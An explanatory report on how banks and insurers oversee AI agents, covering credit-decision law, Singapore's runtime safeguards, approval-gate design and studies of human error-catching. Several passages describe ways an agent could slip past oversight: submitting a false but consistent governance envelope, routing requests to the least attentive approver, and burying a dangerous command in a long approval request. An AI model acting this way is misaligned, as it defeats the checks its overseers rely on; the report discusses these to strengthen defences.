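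The ruling sets no percentage above which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score. Suppose a bank's AI agent recommends refusing 1,000 applications in a month and the loan officers follow the recommendation in 995 of them. The officers may have examined every case and found the agent nearly always right, or they may have accepted its recommendations without examining the cases. A court would want to know which happened, and the bank would need records of what the officers looked at.

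It is uncertain how far the ruling applies within a single bank, because the court was concerned about a gap between two companies that does not arise there. But the bank must still show that it did not base the decision solely on automated processing. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and token review does not count. The law may therefore treat an agent as making the decision even if Han's table of authority would place it under "recommend".

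### What counts as an explanation

Dun & Bradstreet told the Austrian customer that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. This did not help her, because the information she received suggested she was creditworthy. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency should disclose its formula, the value it had given her on each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the result.

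The CJEU put more weight on whether the customer could understand the answer. She has a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data.

A lender with a conventional scoring model can produce this kind of explanation quite easily by rerunning the model with one fact changed. It can then report that the applicant scored 540, below the minimum of 580, but would have scored 610 without the three missed payments. This method is less reliable with a language model, because the answer may change between runs for reasons unrelated to the missed payments, and the model may write a sensible justification that had little to do with the refusal.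 Such a justification would not explain the principles actually applied. A lender can avoid the problem by leaving the score to the conventional model and using the agent to collect documents and write to the customer.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. In finance, these are systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, and car and home insurance are not on the list. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The new date for uses on the high-risk list is 2 December 2027, according to *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării*, a report on the political agreement by the Romanian news agency Mediafax.

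Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output and stop it.

The oversight required by Article 14 does not mean approval of each case. The best evidence is the article's paragraph on remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. The legislators set no such requirement for credit or insurance. A lender could probably satisfy Article 14 with trained staff who monitor refusals, examine doubtful cases and can overrule or suspend the system. It would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR before sending out refusals that no person had considered.

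Insurers face a further restriction because they use medical information. Suppose an AI agent doubles a life insurance premium after reading that the applicant has diabetes. Under the GDPR, a purely automated decision based on health data requires suitable safeguards and either the applicant's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The insurer cannot justify the decision by contractual necessity alone.

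### Britain's right of appeal

Unlike the EU, Britain now by default allows firms to make most significant decisions without human involvement. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. Firms must tell customers about such a decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The old restriction survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, so a British life insurer is in much the same position as an EU one.

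Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". In judging this, firms must consider how far the decision was based on profiling. For an ordinary loan, a British lender gains little by adding a clerk to the process, because a solely automated decision obliges it to offer an appeal, which most lenders would want to do anyway.

### Reasons without an approver in the United States

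In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants to the reasons for a refusal but do not require a person to make the decision or hear an appeal. A lender must tell an applicant the outcome within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the specific principal reasons or tells the applicant she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The rules also cover business borrowers, so the bakery is entitled to a notice even if it is a company.

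If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a second notice. This notice must name the agency that supplied the report, disclose any score the lender used, and explain that the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. It must also state that the agency did not make the decision. The EU Court of Justice rejected that position when SCHUFA argued it.

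In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, proposed changes to the regulation's provisions on discrimination claims and special lending programmes. The proposal would have left the duty to give reasons in place.

Supervisors' guidance goes further than Regulation B but is not binding. According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in its top risk tier and tells examiners that a reviewer may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject or change what the system proposes. Singapore's October guidelines call for stronger controls on AI in credit decisions and insurance underwriting, and highlight the unfair denial of services to individuals, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. The Monetary Authority of Singapore plans to consult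 in 2027 on whether AI agents need separate guidance.

### One refusal under two systems

Suppose Maria applies online for a car loan of 10,000 euros or dollars. The lender's AI agent mistakenly looks up the credit file of another customer with the same surname, finds three missed payments and refuses her within a minute. If the lender is in the EU, assume she has given it explicit consent to automated decisions.

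| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | No person has to look | No person has to look |
| What Maria receives | Notice of the refusal, of the automated assessment and of her right to human review; an explanation if she asks | The principal reasons, or notice that she can ask for them; the credit agency's details and her score |
| When a person looks | After she asks the lender, which normally has a month to respond | If the lender chooses to reconsider; the agency must investigate a dispute, usually within 30 days |
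| What a review can change | The lender can correct the data, reassess her and grant the loan | The agency can correct its own file; only the lender can grant the loan |

Some of the EU protection in the table comes from the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, under which national rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026. It gives borrowers the right to human review whenever the credit assessment *involves* automated processing. This is broader than Article 22, and the right still applies if an officer confirms the agent's recommendation.

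In the United States, Maria orders her free credit report and finds no missed payments on it. The credit agency has nothing to correct, because the lender's agent made the mistake when it matched her name to a file. She can send the report to the lender and ask it to look again. Many lenders would, but Regulation B doesn't require them to.

The EU reviewer can grant the loan, but only if she notices the mix-up. She will notice it if the lender kept the file the agent read and she compares the date of birth in it with Maria's. If she sees only the score and a summary of the missed payments, she will probably confirm the refusal. Even a successful appeal may come too late for Maria to buy the car, and it doesn't help applicants who accept the first refusal.

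Approval beforehand would avoid the delay if the lender places the hold at the right step. Hsu and colleagues describe a loan agent that gathers credit, income and other information, fills in the application and pauses before each write to the lender's systems. An officer could approve every entry as correctly recorded without judging whether Maria should get the loan. A single hold before the refusal goes out, showing the applicant's identity next to the one on the credit file, would protect her better and take less of the officer's time.

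### Approving and refusing are not mirror images

A lender finds out that its agent approved a bad loan when the payments stop, but it usually learns nothing when the agent refuses a good one, because the applicant borrows elsewhere or goes without. A lender that uses its own recorded losses to decide which decisions need human approval will therefore tend to have people review loan approvals but not refusals.

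A calculation shows why refusals are also hard to check. Suppose a lender earns $800 on a $10,000 loan that the borrower repays and loses $6,000 on one that goes into default. It loses money on average if the chance of default is above

800 / (800 + 6,000),

or about 12 per cent. Of 100 applicants just above that cut-off, roughly 88 would have repaid. The lender is not making a mistake when it refuses them, since it can't tell which 88 they are, and a loan officer who reads the same file usually can't either. What an officer can find is a refusal that rests on the wrong facts, such as another person's missed payments or a salary that the agent read as annual when it was monthly.

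The law mostly regulates refusals. US lenders must give reasons to applicants they turn down, but not to those they accept. If a lender offers $6,000 to someone who asked for $10,000, Regulation B treats this as a refusal unless the applicant takes the smaller loan. Since 2025, California has gone further in health insurance by barring insurers from using AI to deny, delay or alter care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make those decisions, but the ban does not cover approvals.

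Approvals can harm customers too, because a borrower who gets a car loan she cannot afford may lose the car and damage her credit record. A lender should still require human approval for large loans and for loans whose repayments would take an unusually large share of the borrower's income. For smaller loans, a reasonable policy is to let the agent approve within limits, and to hold refusals for human review when they are close to the cut-off or two sources disagree about a fact. The remaining refusals can go out with an explanation and a quick way to reach a person.

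Reviewing only the unclear refusals can save a lot of staff time. Suppose a lender refuses 400 applications a day, 60 of which are close calls or contain conflicting data, and each review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing the 60 takes 15 hours of staff time a day, while reviewing all 400 would take 100 hours. An EU lender could limit review to the 60 only if an exception to Article 22 covers the other 340.

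### Card blocks, fraud holds and account closures

Waiting for human approval does the most harm when a fraud is in progress. The table compares four actions that banks often group as "fraud controls".

| Act | Cost of waiting | Cost of a mistake | When a person should look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a card payment | The fraudster gets the goods | A genuine purchase fails | Afterwards, if the customer objects |
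| Hold an outgoing payment | The money may be gone for good | Rent is late or a house purchase falls through | Within hours |
| Release a hold | The customer keeps waiting | The fraudster gets the money | Beforehand for large sums |
| Close an account | Little, if the bank has already restricted it | Salary and bill payments fail | Beforehand |

Card payments leave no time for human approval. Hsu and colleagues use card fraud as their example of the highest tier of autonomy, in which software accepts or declines the payment within milliseconds under preset rules and the bank notifies a person later. The GDPR's preamble allows automated decisions that EU or national law expressly authorises, including for monitoring fraud. EU payments law lets a bank block a card on suspicion of fraud, though it must normally tell the customer at once and lift the block once the reason for it no longer applies.

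Most customers whose payments are blocked in this way may be honest. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the software stops 80 per cent of fraudulent payments and 0.5 per cent of genuine ones. Out of a million payments, it stops 800 fraudulent ones and 4,995 genuine ones, so about six in seven blocked payments are genuine. The bank can correct most of these mistakes within a minute by texting customers to ask whether they made the purchase. A committee that approved the rules in advance would help these customers more than an approver who reviewed individual payments, because the rules determine what share of genuine payments is stopped.

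Holds last longer, so the bank needs people ready to review them. Since October 2024, British payment firms have been allowed to delay an outgoing payment by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. That gives a person time to call the customer, but if nobody does, the delay could cause a house sale to collapse.

Wells Fargo automated account freezes but neglected the process for lifting them. The CFPB found in 2022 that the bank had frozen more than a million customer accounts because a faulty automated filter flagged deposits as possibly fraudulent. Customers could not reach any of their money at the bank for at least two weeks on average. Having a person approve each freeze in advance would hardly have been practical, but the bank could have held only the suspicious deposit and left customers with the rest of their money while someone investigated.

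Releasing a hold on an outgoing payment is more dangerous for the bank than placing one, because the money then leaves. The OCC's top tier therefore includes releasing fraud holds but not placing them. A bank might let an agent release a payment once the customer has confirmed it. This works against a thief who has stolen her card number, because the thief does not have her phone. It fails if a fraudster has persuaded her to send the money herself, because she will confirm the payment, and the fraudster may have coached her on what to tell the bank. For large payments to a new recipient, a trained person should talk to her before the release.

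Closing an account is rarely urgent, because the bank can limit the danger by restricting outgoing payments while a person decides. A careful check before closure matters more when the bank can't fully explain its decision, since a customer can't appeal effectively without knowing what to contest. If the closure follows suspicious activity reports, which the bank must keep secret, she may never get a proper explanation.

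Notice periods also leave time for that check. For accounts opened since 28 April 2026, British payment firms must generally give 90 days' notice of a closure, with specific reasons. Exceptions include suspected serious crime. In the United States, the adverse action rules cover closures of credit accounts but generally not of current accounts. A US bank that wants a person to approve current account closures will mostly have to adopt that rule itself.

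### Does human review make these decisions better?

The most direct test in lending gives little support to the assumption behind human review, that people improve on the machine's decision. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams) studied a US car lender that randomly assigned loan applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did worse on risky and complex ones. Lenders that send their hardest cases to a person may therefore get worse decisions than if they left them to the algorithm.

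However, the study compared people with an algorithm, so it did not test the effect of having a person check an algorithm's decisions. It also provides little evidence about refusals, because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines bail judges who see an algorithm's risk score and may overrule it. When they overruled it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Bail decisions differ from lending decisions, but the finding suggests that a lender should measure each reviewer's performance and give the power to overrule to those who use it well.

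People sometimes notice when a machine is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a US child welfare agency where a software fault had miscalculated some of the risk scores shown to staff. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had other information about the families, including what the caller had reported. A loan officer who sees only the agent's summary has no other information to check it against.

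The evidence on fairness is also discouraging. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that did not. This is unsurprising, because each participant saw only individual recommendations, and bias is hard to spot that way.

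Removing people from lending decisions does not guarantee fairness either. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) found in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* that Black and Latino borrowers in the United States paid higher mortgage rates than other borrowers who posed the same risk to the lender. At online lenders that relied on algorithms, the gaps were similar for one major type of mortgage and smaller for some loans of another type.

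A lender can run its own test by sending a random half of its borderline refusals to an officer and letting the other half stand. It can then compare how the loans the officer approves perform against ordinary loans of similar size. To measure what it loses on the refusals that stand, it would also have to lend to a small random sample of those applicants and accept some defaults.

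## How an approval gate works and how often approvers catch errors

For human approval of a loan refusal or a wire transfer to work, software has to hold the action until a person decides, and that person has to notice if something is wrong. Holding the action is an engineering problem with fairly good solutions, but noticing mistakes is harder. In many experiments, people miss a large share of the errors a machine shows them.

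### One payment through Singapore's runtime safeguards

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore and a group of financial firms published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). It describes a checkpoint between an AI agent's decision and its execution. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, names HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa among the eight industry members that helped write the white paper. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), the paper sets out no supervisory expectations and does not anticipate future ones, so a bank that builds its gate differently breaks no rule.

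Suppose an insurer's AI agent is about to wire a printing company $48,000 for brochures. Under SAFR, the agent first submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of the proposed action, the reason for it and the supporting evidence. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), four components then process the envelope.

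The agent identity component checks that the envelope comes from an agent on the insurer's register. Boksic, writing for a company that sells software for monitoring traffic between systems, points out that the insurer must be able to tell the agent apart from, for example, a developer testing the same payment system.

The controls repository is the insurer's rulebook, which combines company policy, legal requirements, product rules and the mandates users have given the agent. Some rules have a definite answer. In this case, the payment is below the agent's $50,000 limit and the printer is an approved supplier. Other rules call for an estimate, such as whether the evidence in the envelope is good enough. Here the agent cites an email in which the printer gives a new bank account.

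The disposition engine then chooses one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens to the payment | When a person looks |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | It goes out | Perhaps later, in a sample |
| Deny | It stops | Only if someone asks why |
| Escalate | It waits | Before it goes out |
| Observe | It goes out with a flag | Afterwards |

Boksic lists five factors behind the choice: reversibility, financial materiality, the severity of the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty. The engine should escalate the brochure payment because the insurer cannot easily recall a wire and has never paid this account before, even though the payment affects no customer or regulator and $48,000 is a modest sum for an insurer.

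Only "escalate" requires a person to approve an action before it happens. Fintech News Singapore describes the fourth outcome, "observe", as letting an action proceed while flagging it for monitoring, so a payment has already been made by the time anyone reads the flag. An insurer that counted "observe" as human oversight of payments would overstate its protection.

The audit log records the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome, the reason for it and the time each stage took. Nobody can alter an entry without leaving a trace. The times are especially useful because they can later show whether an approver spent two minutes or three seconds on a payment.

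A weakness of this design is that the agent writes the envelope. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that a skilled attacker could make an agent submit a false but internally consistent record. Boksic recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's traffic, which is the kind of product his publisher sells. That would expose an agent that recorded reading a document it never opened. It would not help with the brochure payment if a fraudster wrote the printer's email, because the agent did read that email, so someone would still have to phone the printer on the old number.

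The white paper also criticises today's practice of escalating decisions to people through "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no record for auditors. An approver who receives the brochure payment this way could overlook it for a week, and nobody could later establish what she had seen.

### Design choices that decide whether approval means anything

Singapore also has a voluntary framework for AI agents in every industry, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in January 2026. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises firms to require human approval at "significant checkpoints", which include high-stakes or irreversible actions, behaviour that is unusual for the agent, and anything above a limit the user has set. The brochure payment meets two of these criteria because it is irreversible and unusual.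 IMDA's May 2026 revision added more advice on keeping approvals from becoming a formality.

The approver should authorise one exact action, and the approval should lapse if any detail changes. Suppose she approves $48,000 to the printer's old account, and the agent then reads the email and replaces the account number. If the gate recorded only that a payment to the printer was approved, the money would go to the new account. The software can instead calculate a short code from the payee, account, amount and date when she approves, and calculate it again just before release. If even one digit has changed, the codes will differ and the payment will return to her queue. *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), an individual's proposal that the Internet Engineering Task Force hosts as work in progress, also puts its control at the last step before funds move.

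IMDA describes how Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, handles a command that a developer has already allowed, such as one that fetches a web page. If a later command begins the same way but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. But the developer can also approve some commands permanently for a project. Nobody reviews later commands covered by a permanent approval, so a finance firm should treat that approval as delegated authority, with written limits and an expiry date.

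The request should show the source evidence next to the proposal. For the brochures, the approver needs the invoice, the delivery record, and the old and new account numbers. The software should take these directly from the firm's records, since a summary by the agent will repeat any mistake the agent made. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. It also advises keeping requests short. The gate can keep the request short and still provide the evidence by putting the discrepancy at the top ("account never used before") and the documents one click away.

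An agent that writes its own approval request can also hide something in it. In 2025, researchers at the security company Checkmarx showed that an attacker could make a coding agent surround a dangerous command with so much harmless text that the user would probably not scroll far enough to see it. Software with a fixed template, rather than the agent, should therefore lay out the request, with the amount and the recipient always in the same place.

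Approvers need authority, knowledge and time, and one person may not have all three. The clerk who deals with the printer knows it has banked in the same town for years, but may not be allowed to release $48,000. The finance director can release it but has never heard of the printer. The gate could send the payment first to the clerk, to confirm the account, and then to the director with the clerk's note.

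An approver who has five hours a day for payments and needs four minutes for each can review 75. If the agent sends her 200, she has 90 seconds for each and will have to skip some checks. Most systems would let the queue grow and the reviews get shorter. A safer gate would limit how many requests each approver receives and make the agent wait.

The gate should treat a lack of response as a refusal. IMDA's revision recommends denying an action by default when approvers are unreachable. If nobody answers, the printer is paid a day late, which does the insurer little harm. Default denial doesn't suit a report with a legal deadline, so the gate should pass the report to a second approver early enough to meet the deadline. The agent also needs a defined way to stop. Sato (2026), in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*, a draft technical standard, warns that an agent without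 one may proceed beyond its authority. Sato proposes that the agent stop when a decision exceeds its authority, when policy calls for human judgement, or when it reaches the limits of its competence. Software can enforce the first two conditions, but the third depends on the agent recognising its own limits, which language models do unreliably.

A firm should also limit batch approval. If a manager releases 200 payments with one click and the agent gets one in 200 wrong, each batch contains one wrong payment on average, and the batch total will usually look normal. Batch approval is reasonable for payments that software has already matched to an order and a delivery, but a payment to a new account should never be in a batch.

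Finally, the agent should not choose its approver. An agent with instructions to pay invoices promptly and a record of past requests could learn, without any intent to deceive, to send new requests to whichever manager answers fastest. That manager may also be the one who reads least. The gate should pick the approver from the firm's table of delegated authority and rotate among those who qualify. It should also keep a rejection attached to the invoice, so the agent can't submit the same payment to someone else.

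### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Hardly any published research measures how often bank staff stop an AI agent's wrong payments, so a firm has to rely on evidence from other kinds of work.

Checking a spreadsheet is one of the closest tasks. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave students a spreadsheet with planted errors. Individuals found 63 per cent of the errors, and teams of three found 83 per cent. If the three members of a team had missed errors independently, they would have found

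1 − 0.37³,

or about 95 per cent. Some errors were evidently hard for everyone. The students also knew that they were looking for errors and had no other work to do, so an approver with a queue will probably find fewer.

People who rely on a computer's advice can miss errors they would otherwise catch. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had 80 students run a simulated flight, half of them with a usually reliable computer that monitored the instruments and recommended what to do. When the computer failed to flag a problem, the students who had it missed the problem 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for those without it. When its recommendation was wrong, they followed it 65 per cent of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. An approver who relies on the agent's figure when she has the invoice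 on her screen is in a similar position. However, the students were not professionals, and they were doing several tasks at once.

Experienced reviewers catch more errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Mammograms are more ambiguous than account numbers, so these results probably exaggerate how often an approver would accept the wrong account. They are more relevant to judgements such as whether a customer's deposits are suspicious.

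In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors whose advice did not contain those errors. The drop was smaller than in the mammography study, but the score also covers the three cases in which both groups had sound advice.

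In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent on simulated everyday tasks, including credit card payments and flight bookings. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and people could intervene at both stages. Their involvement helped when the plan was good, but they too easily trusted plans that were plausible but wrong. The tasks resemble an approver's work, although the participants had neither their own money nor their jobs at stake.

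*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of the steps an agent had taken on a computer. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy hardly improved. If a firm redesigns its approval screen, faster reviews and more confident approvers may therefore not mean that approvers are catching more errors.

All of these experiments contained far more errors than an approver would see at work, and people tend to miss things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. An agent that gets one payment in 200 wrong has an error rate of 0.5 per cent, which is lower still. So as an agent improves, its approvers may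 catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. Fewer wrong payments can still get through overall. If the error rate falls from 5 to 0.5 per cent and the catch rate from 80 to 60 per cent, the share of payments that are wrong and get through falls from 1 to 0.2 per cent.

Finance professionals can also trust machines too little. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a company's estimate. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. An approver with the same distrust might reject sound proposals, so a firm needs to count wrong rejections as well as missed errors.

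Data from products in use agree with the laboratory studies but are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of permission requests. Its study *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had apparently moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Unlike payments clerks, programmers can take this risk, because they can undo most of what a coding agent does.

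The 93 per cent acceptance rate does not show that users were careless, because careful and careless approvers can have almost the same rate. If an agent gets one proposal in 200 wrong, a perfect approver accepts 99.5 per cent of proposals and an approver who reads nothing accepts 100 per cent.

Design affects how readily people click through warnings. In a study of more than 25 million browser warnings, Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that people went past 70 per cent of Google Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33 per cent of Mozilla Firefox's. The two browsers had different users, which may explain some of the gap, but Firefox also required more clicks to continue.

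Making people think before they see the machine's answer also helps. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar techniques with 199 people. Participants who used these techniques accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who only received an explanation, but they liked the most effective techniques least. This gives some support to IMDA's suggestion that approvers write down their reasons before deciding on a high-risk act, though writing a reason is less demanding than working out an independent answer. Requiring either for every payment would be too slow, and approvers would soon paste in the same sentence each time.

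### Citigroup's payment to Revlon's lenders

In 2020, three people approved a Citigroup payment that was more than a hundred times too large. The money went to recipients outside the bank, unlike the $81 trillion that Citigroup credited by mistake in 2024.

Citibank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it intended to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. A few lenders were leaving the loan that day. The practical way to pay them in the bank's software, Flexcube, was to enter the whole loan as though Revlon were repaying it and direct the principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank. The bank's instructions required staff to enter this account in three fields, named "principal", "front" and "fund".

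| Person | What he saw | Why he let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor in India, who prepared the payment | The three fields, of which he filled in only "principal" | He believed that this field was enough to keep the principal inside the bank |
| Second contractor in India, who checked it | The same entry | He believed the same |
| Citibank manager in Delaware, who gave final approval | The same entry, with the internal account under "principal" | He believed the same, and confirmed that the principal was going to the internal account |

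Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank and asked whether to continue, but the warning did not state the amount. All three men expected $7.8 million of interest to leave the bank, so the warning matched their plan. Citibank sent the lenders almost $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. The first contractor noticed the error the next day, during a routine check.

The manager, like his two colleagues, read the entry before approving it and drew the wrong conclusion. A fourth approver who saw the same screen and held the same belief would probably have made the same mistake. Similarly, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that pairs of people in a simulated cockpit were as likely as individuals to follow a wrong instruction from the computer. Training about automation bias did reduce that kind of error.

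Showing the amount about to leave the bank next to the interest due would have helped more than adding another person, because none of the three would have needed to know how the fields worked. The approver of an AI agent's payment needs the same kind of display. An agent's proposal often consists of settings and codes, and the approver should see what they will do.

Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. In February 2021 a federal judge in New York ruled that they could. Under the state's "discharge for value" rule, a creditor who is paid money it is owed by mistake may keep it if it had no notice of the mistake. The transfers matched to the cent what Revlon owed, and the judge thought it would have been almost irrational for the lenders to suspect that a bank like Citibank had made such an error.

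An appeals court set the ruling aside in September 2022. The loan was not due until 2023, Revlon was in serious financial trouble, and nobody had announced an early repayment. The court held that these facts should have led a prudent lender to ask, and that a simple enquiry would have revealed the mistake. It also held that the rule did not apply to a debt that was not yet due. Citibank was entitled to its money, but establishing this took two years. A firm that rates a payment as reversible because the law would probably return the money should allow for a similar delay.

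### Testing approvers with logs and planted errors

Hsu and colleagues propose classifying an AI system by its approval logs rather than its settings. In T2 of their five autonomy tiers, which run from T0 to T4, a person approves every material action. In T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. If the settings require approval but the logs show that approvers accept proposals by reflex, the system counts as T3. The firm may then find that the agent has more freedom than its policy permits.

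Staying in T2 should depend on whether approvers take time over proposals and sometimes edit or reject them. The firm should also record whether the screen named the account or document the action would affect and showed the consequences. IMDA's revision recommends tracking rejections and response times, and looking for approvers whose decisions differ markedly from their colleagues'.

Response times are the most informative of these. If reading an invoice takes at least 30 seconds and an approver releases most payments within five seconds, she is not reading most of the invoices. Rejection rates are harder to interpret. If she rejects one payment in 400, she could be inattentive or the agent could be very good, and the only way to tell is to count the errors she missed.

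Hsu and colleagues therefore suggest planting errors. The firm periodically inserts proposals that contain a material mistake, such as a wrong account number, and counts how many the approver stops. Software blocks any that the approver misses before they take effect. Airports have long tested their security staff this way by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

Suppose a firm plants 40 wrong payments in a quarter and the approver stops 26. Her measured catch rate is 65 per cent, but with so few tests the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 50 to 78 per cent. That range is still precise enough to be useful, because with the costs from the earlier break-even example, the payment size above which review is worthwhile falls between about $2,600 and $4,000.

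The test can mislead in several ways. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the approver's score will be too high, so the firm should copy mistakes that its agent has actually made. An approver who rejects everything would score 100 per cent, which is another reason to count wrong rejections. The tests can also raise the catch rate, because they make errors more common. If the approver sees 4,000 real payments in the quarter, 20 of them wrong, the planted errors raise the share of wrong payments from 0.5 to about 1.5 per cent, and she will probably catch a larger share of them. This is a benefit while the tests continue, but the firm should not assume that the rate will hold once they stop.

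The test must intercept every planted error that an approver misses, because a planted payment that goes through loses real money and a planted suspicious activity report that gets filed would be a false statement to the government. For filings, it is safer to run the test on a copy of the approval screen that is not connected to the authority's system, even though approvers might recognise the copy.

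An agent in T3 needs a different test because a person sees only the cases it passes on. Hsu and colleagues would measure whether the agent asks for help at the right moments, how long a person takes to respond, and how long that person then needs to take competent control. A quick response is not enough if the person then spends 20 minutes working out what the agent has already done.

Hsu and colleagues allow outside assessors to run most of their tests, but they say this one requires the firm's own logs. A vendor may have measured how well approvers performed in a demonstration, but that is very weak evidence of how a particular bank's staff perform on a busy Friday afternoon.

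### Hard limits or human approval

If approvers miss so much, a firm might do better to rely on limits enforced by software. *Response to Consultation*, which the company GOLDAi submitted to the Financial Stability Board (an international coordinator of financial regulators), argues that people can't monitor agents' decisions in real time at scale. It also warns that a bank's authority to act may come to depend on how a model behaves, without anyone having decided that it should. GOLDAi would prefer fixed rules set by the institution to authorise regulated acts. It is an interested party, but others make similar points. Hsu and colleagues think a T4 agent, which acts without approval inside tested limits, may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable.

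A limit applies in the same way to every payment, while a human approver can tire. It can also reduce the number of requests people must read. Anthropic reported in *Beyond Permission Prompts* (2025) that confining its coding agent to certain files and network connections cut permission requests by 84 per cent in internal use. The brokers' automatic checks on share orders work on the same principle.

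These advantages depend on enforcing the limit outside the model, as IMDA's revision recommends. The revision describes a payroll agent at the data company Terminal 3 that works this way. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources signs a digital credential that lists the records the agent may use and caps its total transfers at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Separate hardware then blocks anything outside those terms.

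But someone has to think of a limit beforehand. A ceiling on the payroll would not by itself stop the agent from overpaying one employee and underpaying another. The brochure payment is within the agent's limit and goes to an approved supplier, and a rule about new accounts would stop it only if the insurer had written one. A person may notice something that no rule covers, for example that the printer's email is unusually formal or that nobody ordered any brochures. SAFR tries to catch such cases by treating novelty as a reason to escalate. But software can recognise novelty only by comparing an action with a record of normal ones, and a competent fraudster will try to make the invoice look normal.

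Experiments have had mixed results on whether people notice these things. The students in the flight simulation ignored contradictory instruments, but the child welfare staff described earlier, who had information that the software lacked, were less likely to follow faulty scores. The argument for human judgement in novel cases is therefore strongest when the approver has information that the agent doesn't.

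A firm can use both fixed rules and a human approver, and a simple calculation suggests that it should. Suppose an agent makes 100 wrong proposals and an approver alone would stop half of them. Rules against duplicates, unknown accounts and mismatched amounts might stop 60, leaving 40 for the approver. If she still catches half, 20 get through instead of 50. She may do worse, since the rules have removed the easy errors and the remaining ones are rarer. But even if she catches only 30 per cent, 28 get through, which is still fewer than the 50 she would miss without the rules.

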